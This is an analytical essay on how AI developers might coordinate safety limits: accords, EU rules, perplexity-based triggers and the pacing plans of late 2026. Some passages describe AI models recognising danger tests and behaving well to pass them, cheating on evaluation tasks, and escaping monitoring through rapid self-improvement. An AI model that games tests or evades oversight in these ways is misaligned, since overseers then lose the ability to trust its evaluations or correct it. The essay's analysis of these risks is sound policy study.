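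Zuckerberg talked often with Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick while they settled the principles, according to TecnoAndroid. He welcomed the result as "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). So a leading opponent of coordinated pacing seems to have had more influence on the common text than the strongest supporter of pacing did.

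Signing the accord didn't settle the dispute. In a smaller meeting after lunch, Huang challenged Amodei's public statements about what AI can do, according to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (2026) and Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026). Amodei answered that the industry owed the public honesty about capabilities and risks. Zuckerberg said that the best solution was for the whole industry to follow the principles it had just agreed. Dagens PS's *Techmiljardärerna rök ihop om AI bakom Vita husets stängda dörrar*, however, quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calling the occasion one of the most constructive and collegial industry meetings he had ever seen. The accounts could both be accurate, since the participants may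 have argued politely about a question the accord does not address.

### A weak floor for everyone or a strict one for a few

A safety floor that every developer has to sign can be no stricter than the least worried developer will accept. The worried developers could agree on a stricter floor among themselves, but the others would stay free to take their customers. A small calculation shows how large each drawback is. Its model and numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the people involved.

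In this example, three developers put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 7% and 25%, and each is responsible for a third of the danger. As before, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A binding floor of strictness s, between 0 and 1, removes a share s of the danger created by each developer that keeps it. Each of those developers loses s², measured in units of the value of winning.

If all three join, a developer whose believed risk is q gains

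9qs − s².

For the 2% developer, this is positive only while s is below 0.18. A floor that everyone accepts can therefore remove at most 18% of the danger.

If the other two go ahead without the sceptic, their restraint affects only two thirds of the danger, and each gains

6qs − s².

The 7% developer will now accept any strictness up to 0.42. At that level, the two of them remove 28% of the danger, more than the universal floor does.

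The sceptic is happiest with this arrangement. By its own estimate, it gains 0.05 from the others' restraint and gives up nothing, whereas even its favourite universal floor would be worth only 0.008 to it. Any business it takes from the other two is an additional gain.

Losing business to the sceptic can also weaken the stricter floor. If it doubles the cost of restraint for the other two developers, the 7% developer accepts a strictness of at most 0.21, and the floor removes only 14% of the danger. If the least careful developer alone determines the danger, as in Polborn's model, a floor without the sceptic removes none of it.

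In September 2026 the three companies that Forbes regards as the leading laboratories were also the most open to common standards. That favours a strict safety floor that covers only a few firms, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that is behind adds no danger until it reaches the front. The floor's useful life would depend on how quickly Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer could catch up while the leaders held back.

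### The European code of practice

The European Union had introduced a voluntary code a year earlier, but one backed by a law. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published the code of practice, written by independent experts, which explains how to meet these duties. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

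OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

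From 2 August 2025 the Act's duties applied to every company that put a new general-purpose model on the European market, whether or not it had signed the code. Had the code been purely voluntary, Meta could have benefited from the others' care without taking the same care itself, like the sceptic in the calculation. Instead, it had given up only the easiest way to show that it complied. The Commission said it would mainly check whether signatories were following the code, while other companies would have to show that their own methods were good enough and could expect more requests for information. The Commission's power under the Act to fine model makers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover began on 2 August 2026.

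The law therefore greatly reduces what a company can gain by refusing to sign. The least worried company also no longer sets the level of the floor, because legislators have set a minimum without needing its consent. The companies that signed have less reason to fear that caution will put them at a disadvantage in Europe.

This solution has gaps. The Act's duties are general, so a company that hasn't signed the code can argue for a lenient reading until the Commission or a court rejects it. The power to impose fines was less than two months old when the American companies signed their accord, so it was untested as a deterrent. Neither the Act nor the code limits the speed of development. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta said in 2024 it would do with a version of Llama that handled images as well as text.

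Hassabis's standards body would eventually have had similar power over the American market, which none of these companies could easily leave. That may be why its opponents fought it while it was still voluntary. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, considers a coordinated slowdown highly unrealistic. But she told the Associated Press that governments could hold companies responsible for the risks they create or limit their data centres' access to electricity and water. Neither measure would require the companies to agree with one another.

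### Whether beliefs explain the split

Only two of the six companies' positions closely match what their leaders think about the risk. Amodei is very worried and wants the strictest floor, while Huang is unworried and wants none.

| Company | Leader's stated view of the risk | Standards body | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | For | For |
| OpenAI | "Very low" | For | For |
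| Google | "Definitely non-zero" | For | For |
| xAI | 10% to 20% | Against | For, but with no plan |
| Meta | No published estimate | Against | Against |
| Nvidia | Fears are exaggerated | Against | Against |

Musk's risk estimate is among the highest in the group, yet he reportedly helped stop the standards body. Altman calls the risk very low but supports a standards body. Altman's support could reflect his low stated tolerance for risk, but Musk's reported opposition is harder to explain by risk tolerance.

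Commercial position explains the middle column better. The three leading laboratories supported the body, and the three companies outside that group opposed it. Drawing on the Financial Times, 정 (2026) describes the companies' interests in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*. Nvidia sells more chips when companies build more AI and more data centres. Meta, one of its main customers, is expanding an open system that other developers can use and adapt. It worries that rules imposed before release would favour large companies with closed models.

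This kind of regulation poses a special problem for open models, because a company can't withdraw a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once it has published them. Hassabis wanted developers to work with the standards body on dangerous flaws found after release, which is much easier for a company that runs its model on its own servers.

The two explanations mostly predict the same behavior, so they are hard to separate with only six companies. Executives may also come to believe what suits their business. Huang has an obvious reason to think fears about AI are exaggerated, but he may still be sincere.

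The best evidence comes from cases where a company's beliefs conflict with its interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about €1.7 trillion, according to TecnoAndroid, and a slowdown could threaten the growth its investors are paying for. Its support for pacing therefore suggests that belief matters, although a limit that also held back its rivals would hurt it much less. xAI's conduct in Europe also suggests that belief matters. It accepted the chapter on serious risks and refused those on transparency and copyright, as one would expect from a company whose owner takes catastrophe seriously and dislikes most other regulation.

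Musk's two positions are consistent if he objected to the people who would write the rules. 정 reports that he agrees with slowing down but is wary of letting large AI companies control an oversight body, and he was in a legal dispute with OpenAI at the time. More evidence of danger would do little to ease that wariness. A board he trusted might have won his support without changing his estimate of the risk, so joint evaluations would be the wrong remedy for this part of the disagreement.

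### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry, or its largest firms, gains control of the rules that govern it and uses them for its own benefit. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, has warned that the big AI companies could use safety as a pretext for rules that favour them. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described their safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors through compliance costs. 정 reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, and that OpenAI's spending roughly doubled to $2.22 million. These sums are trivial for companies of their size, but the increases show a growing interest in who writes the rules.

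Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan on similar grounds. He wrote that a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on standards and speed limits for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". AI Central makes the same charge against the White House accord. If Congress later turns the four layers into law, the signatories will have written rules they already satisfy, while smaller developers will have to build new teams and pay for audits.

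The design of Hassabis's body is part of the reply. It would exempt less advanced models, including those from start-ups and universities, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* explains, and would give open-source developers seats on the board. That protects companies that stay small more than it protects an ambitious challenger, which would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. The body would also decide which models counted as advanced, and the industry would provide most of its money.

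How strong the charge is depends on the kind of floor. Audits and paperwork cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they tend to protect incumbents. A limit on how far anyone may advance beyond the current frontier restricts the leaders first and gives the others time to catch up. But a limit on how fast each company may improve would preserve the existing ranking, which is much closer to what the critics fear. A trailing company would have good reason to be suspicious of a pacing proposal that didn't specify which kind of limit it involved.

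A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs. DuPont hoped to sell expensive substitutes for CFCs, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. The critics aren't disinterested either. Sacks still has financial ties to a venture capital firm with extensive stakes in AI, according to The Daily Beast. These interests are a reason to examine who would control a safety floor, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

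Handing the job to the government removes the companies' control but risks giving it to the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Events in November gave this argument some support. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been told to report informally to a White House office. A developer out of favour with the president might reasonably doubt that such an agency would treat it fairly. The government had already temporarily banned two of Anthropic's models, and a dispute with the Pentagon had put the company on a blacklist.

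Private auditors from outside a company are not necessarily independent of it. The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor, so a company that dislikes one auditor's findings can look for another. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told the Associated Press that auditing would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settled their measures and made them public.

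## Limits triggered by shared measurements, and the proposals of November 2026

The White House accord contains no limit on speed, and a sceptical developer has little reason to sign a limit that takes effect immediately. It might accept a *conditional limit*, which binds only once an agreed measurement reaches an agreed value, called the trigger. A developer that doubts its models will ever reach the trigger can sign the same text as one that expects to reach it within a year.

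### What a conditional limit costs each developer

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed an early version of the idea. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a developer found one, it would stop certain work and tell the others, who would stop related work too. They would resume only after studying the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, commit to it by contract, or share an auditor. Governments could also require it by law.

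In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who has since joined Anthropic, popularised the name *if-then commitments* for promises of this form: if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) admits that these commitments are often vague and poorly justified, but defends them as a first version that a company can try out and improve, as it would a product.

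That is a reasonable defence of a company's own policy, but a shared limit needs firmer terms. If each party can revise the trigger alone, a party about to reach it will be tempted to move it, as nine of the twelve leading AI companies reportedly did with their own thresholds.

Suppose, for illustration, that a limit would cost a developer 5 units of profit once it applies. An unconditional limit costs the full 5. If the developer sees only a 5% chance that the trigger will be reached, a conditional limit has an expected cost of 0.25, and good publicity or the prospect of avoiding a stricter law could easily be worth that much. A developer that puts the chance at 60% has an expected cost of 3, but it would lose the profit only if the trigger is reached, which is when it most wants everyone to slow down.

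The sceptic therefore gives up little by signing. Once models reach the trigger, complying means giving up the full 5, and the sceptic may prefer to leave. Its choice then depends largely on what the trigger measures.

Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and has a compliance threshold of 10%. The trigger is a test result that appears 80% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 3.5% of the time if it isn't. The developer therefore gives the result about a 5% chance of appearing. If it does appear, the developer's estimate of the risk rises to 32%, which is above its threshold, so the evidence that activates the limit also gives the developer a reason to keep it.

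If the trigger is instead a level of general capability that the same developer is 95% sure its models will reach, signing has an expected cost of 4.75. Reaching the trigger can't raise the developer's estimate of the risk above 2.1%, because the developer already expected its models to reach that level.

The 2% developer can expect at most a one-in-five chance that its estimate will ever reach 10%, so only a trigger it thought unlikely could raise its estimate that far. The trigger must also be more likely to occur if a catastrophe is approaching.

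A worried developer may still prefer the capability trigger, because the test in the example misses one catastrophe in five, and a limit that applies only once danger is visible may come too late if control can fail suddenly. The two developers would probably argue about the trigger almost as much as about an unconditional limit.

### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit based largely on capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. *Perplexity* measures how well it predicts. The model reads text it has not trained on and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that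 actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI published scores for its own models, measured on data from its internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The table's two middle columns convert these scores, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The descriptions come mostly from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

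| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in written steps |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | A model that solved open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | New capabilities that nobody has identified yet |

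Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they meet a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Later limits would work the same way. He thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up, even with help from AI.

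Models will reach a log-perplexity of 0.7 whether or not they are dangerous, so even a developer that correctly believes the danger is small expects to bear the cost of the limit. By itself, this trigger is close to the second example above, in which signing cost 4.75 and reaching the trigger did not change anyone's beliefs.

The milestone could reduce the expected loss from the limit. A sceptic that is 90% sure researchers will have better monitors before anyone reaches the limit would expect to lose only 0.5. The limit would then restrict developers only if models advanced faster than the tools for monitoring them, which is much closer to a measure of danger. But a sceptic might believe both that current models are harmless and that a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring will take five years. It would lose out during those years even if it was right about the danger.

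Nobody can estimate these costs yet. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki gave no value for the first limit and no starting date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he also did not settle on a milestone, a way to measure it or someone to verify it.

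### The case for perplexity all the same

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. But they can measure perplexity during training and stop at an agreed value, before they know which new capabilities further training would produce. Perplexity is also harder for a model to fake than a behavioural test, because it is calculated from predictions of ordinary text rather than from how the model acts.

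Lawmakers have often used computing power to decide which models to regulate, but a cap on computing power would miss gains from using the same amount more efficiently. A perplexity limit would catch those gains if they improved pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who notes that much of AI's acceleration of research seems to come from such gains. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric to create limits around.

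A precise number also gives developers an agreed limit, and in the threshold experiments players cooperated only when they knew almost exactly where the threshold was.

Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Teaching a model to reason in steps makes it far more capable without improving its score. thezvi observes that on OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. A developer that reaches a perplexity limit today could likewise move its staff and computing power to reasoning and keep making progress.

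Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft got around this by using OpenAI's method of dividing text and, with permission, OpenAI's test data. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Suleyman suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead of per token.

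The choice of test data would matter a great deal in an agreement, because a developer could evade the limit by deliberately scoring worse. Companies usually cheat on a test by training on the answers, which here would bring them closer to the limit. If the test consists of computer code, a developer could train on less code of that kind and stay under the limit with a model just as capable in other areas. The parties would need several sets of test data, preferably chosen too late for anyone to train around them.

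O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects more broadly that a text-prediction score can't show what an agent will do once it has access to other computer systems. He would instead test in isolation whether models complete tasks, respect the limits of their permissions and behave safely. Those tests are closer to the danger trigger that a sceptic could accept, but a model can recognise them and a developer can dispute them.

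OpenAI did accept a disadvantage by publishing its scores, which show competitors how far it has got. Microsoft has followed, but while Suleyman endorsed the openness, he committed only to sharing data, not to keeping a limit. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. One innocent explanation, which thezvi considers plausible, is that Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, so securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December.

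### Wang's warning at Meta

Hours after Pachocki's post, Alexandr Wang published his own warning. Wang runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's most advanced models, and his view matters because Meta's chief executive has never given a risk estimate. According to Asianet Newsable, Wang wrote that AI would become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, and that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" if that process were fully unconstrained. He called for urgent progress on safety, alignment and security.

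The statement does not bind Meta, and Expansión notes that Wang named no specific changes. When readers asked how the warning fitted with his job, he pointed to the delay of Muse and to Zuckerberg's request about computing power. Zuckerberg had used both points in September to argue against coordination.

The wording is also easy to accept, because almost anyone can oppose "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, including a company that thinks its current precautions are enough of a constraint. Still, Wang has publicly accepted that one particular development would be dangerous, which is more than Zuckerberg has done. A conditional limit that took effect once AI was speeding up its own development by an agreed amount would be a fair test of whether he means it and whether Meta would let him sign.

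### The plans of 30 November

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI both published plans on 30 November. Democrats had won both houses of Congress that month and would take control in January, which made AI legislation more likely, although Trump still opposed broad restrictions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would look for dangers such as loss of control. The government could block training or release if it found an unacceptable risk.

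The testing rule would limit a developer only if tests showed danger, so a sceptical developer that expects its models to pass should find it little burden. Under the speed limit, by contrast, a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones for 60 to 90 days after training it. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

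Every new frontier model triggers the waiting period, however safe it is, but how much the wait slows development depends on how fast AI is improving itself. If each generation takes a year to build, a 90-day wait changes little, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If AI shortened the cycle to a month, the wait would be longer than the cycle, and new models could take over the work of improving their successors at most about four times a year. A sceptic who doubts that AI will soon build its own successors therefore gives up little by accepting the rule, while one who expects rapid self-improvement and thinks it harmless gives up a lot.

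Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment, which would allow about 26 such handovers a year. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which let the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Unlike the summer's pauses, this seems to be a sacrifice Anthropic made before anything had gone wrong. But as thezvi points out, Anthropic says in its share prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so investors have no promise that it will delay a model again.

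People more worried than Amodei find these proposals much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the inadequacy of a 14-day wait almost beyond words. If runaway self-improvement takes six more generations of models, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the wait adds at most 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 days under the law Amodei recommends. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

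Altman and Brockman propose shared standards for developers in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their two principles. The first would limit how intelligent AI may become compared with people, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. This limit could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity and other evaluations would define the thresholds, and the conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

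| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Legislators and regulators | Developers, through common standards |
| What starts it | A new frontier model, or a test that finds unacceptable risk | A capability threshold based on perplexity and other evaluations |
| What ends it | The passing of time, or evidence of safety | Evidence of adequate safeguards, beginning with monitoring |
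| What the company has done alone | A 14-day wait and a delay to its next model | Published its perplexity scores |

The plans overlap more than the table shows. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has also favoured checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain capability must be shown to have specific safety properties before it goes further. A law could include OpenAI's thresholds as easily as Anthropic's waiting period.

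The proposals differ most on who could make a reluctant company follow the rules. Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A law would bind Meta and xAI whatever they believed, while a common standard would need their agreement. But developers could adopt a standard within weeks, and Congress may not pass a law for years, if at all.

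On paper, OpenAI's proposed limit on AI intelligence relative to people goes further than anything in Amodei's plan. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control of the future. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" and says its details will matter a lot. The main detail is how to measure the limit, and perplexity can't be used for that because nobody knows what score corresponds to being smarter than people.

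### Whether tests can supply a trigger both sides trust

Rival developers can test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did less well than OpenAI's reasoning models against some attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. On questions designed to provoke factual errors, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

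Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. Models from both companies were sometimes too agreeable to users.

Each company therefore learned something unwelcome about its own products from a competitor. But each chose its own tests, and neither had agreed to do anything if the results were bad. A trigger requires both companies to agree on the test and the consequence beforehand, and to include unreleased models. The two companies were already among the most willing to cooperate, so the exercise is weak evidence of how Meta or xAI would react to a rival's findings.

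The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could supply the missing access. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, which published findings in November, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI has let METR and Redwood Research carry out a pilot review, which falls short of continuing access.

According to METR's November findings, reported by The Straits Times, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This speed-up could be a promising trigger for a limit. If one evaluator measured it the same way at every leading developer, the limit could take effect when the speed-up reached, say, five times. A sceptic who thinks self-improvement will stall would expect never to reach that point, and a worried developer would get a limit before self-improvement got out of control.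 The measure tracks loss of human oversight better than perplexity does, although someone who expects self-improvement to be fast and safe would still object.

The parties would also need to agree on what a test result means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing to a common assessment. It summarises the evidence on advanced AI for governments and records where experts disagree, including about how likely a loss of control is. Such a report could help developers agree on which tests to rely on, but it appears too rarely to trigger limits itself. The 2026 report also warns that pre-release test results often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

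If models can recognise a danger test, a passing result loses much more of its value as evidence than an alarming one does. In the earlier example, the alarming result appears 80% of the time if catastrophe is coming. Suppose dangerous models now recognise the test and behave well in half the cases where they would otherwise have failed, so that the figure drops to 40%. An alarm still raises the 2% developer's estimate to 19%, above its threshold. But a pass that would have lowered a worried developer's estimate from 25% to about 6% now lowers it only to 17%. The limit also stays inactive in 60% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming, instead of 20%.

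Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get even worse as models become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. If he is right, worried developers will want limits that start automatically and end only when a developer proves its models safe, while sceptics will consider that proof impossible.

Even an honest measurement of a single capability can depend on a disputed choice. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. If developers had agreed to stop at 100 hours, a sceptic could cite the low estimate to argue that the model was far below the limit, while a worried rival could cite the high one to argue that it had passed the limit long ago. If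 time horizons doubled every four months, the two estimates would be about a year and a half of progress apart. Developers would have to agree on how to score cheating before testing, while nobody knew whom the choice would favour.

Developers would also have to agree on who does the testing. The Los Angeles Times reported that critics of Amodei's September proposal asked how independent the assessors would be and who would write their standards. Hot Air, which is openly hostile to Anthropic, claims that outside auditing would put the company's own associates in charge of the whole industry. Its evidence is personal and financial ties within the AI safety field, which don't prove that anyone controls a test result. But even without proof, a sceptical company could reject an alarming result from an evaluator it didn't choose. Developers worried about catastrophic risk would be just as suspicious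 of an evaluator chosen by Meta or Nvidia.

One solution is to choose evaluators the way arbitrators are often chosen in commercial disputes, where each side appoints one and those two choose a third. Suppose each of the three evaluators catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. An alarm from one evaluator is then 8 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, which is a Bayes factor of 8. If a limit starts when at least two of the three raise the alarm, and their errors are independent, the panel catches about 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm less than 3% of the time, which raises the Bayes factor to 32. Evaluators who use the same tests will make many of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller. A sceptic would still find the panel's alarm harder to dismiss, because at least one evaluator raising it would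 be someone the sceptic had appointed or its appointee had accepted.
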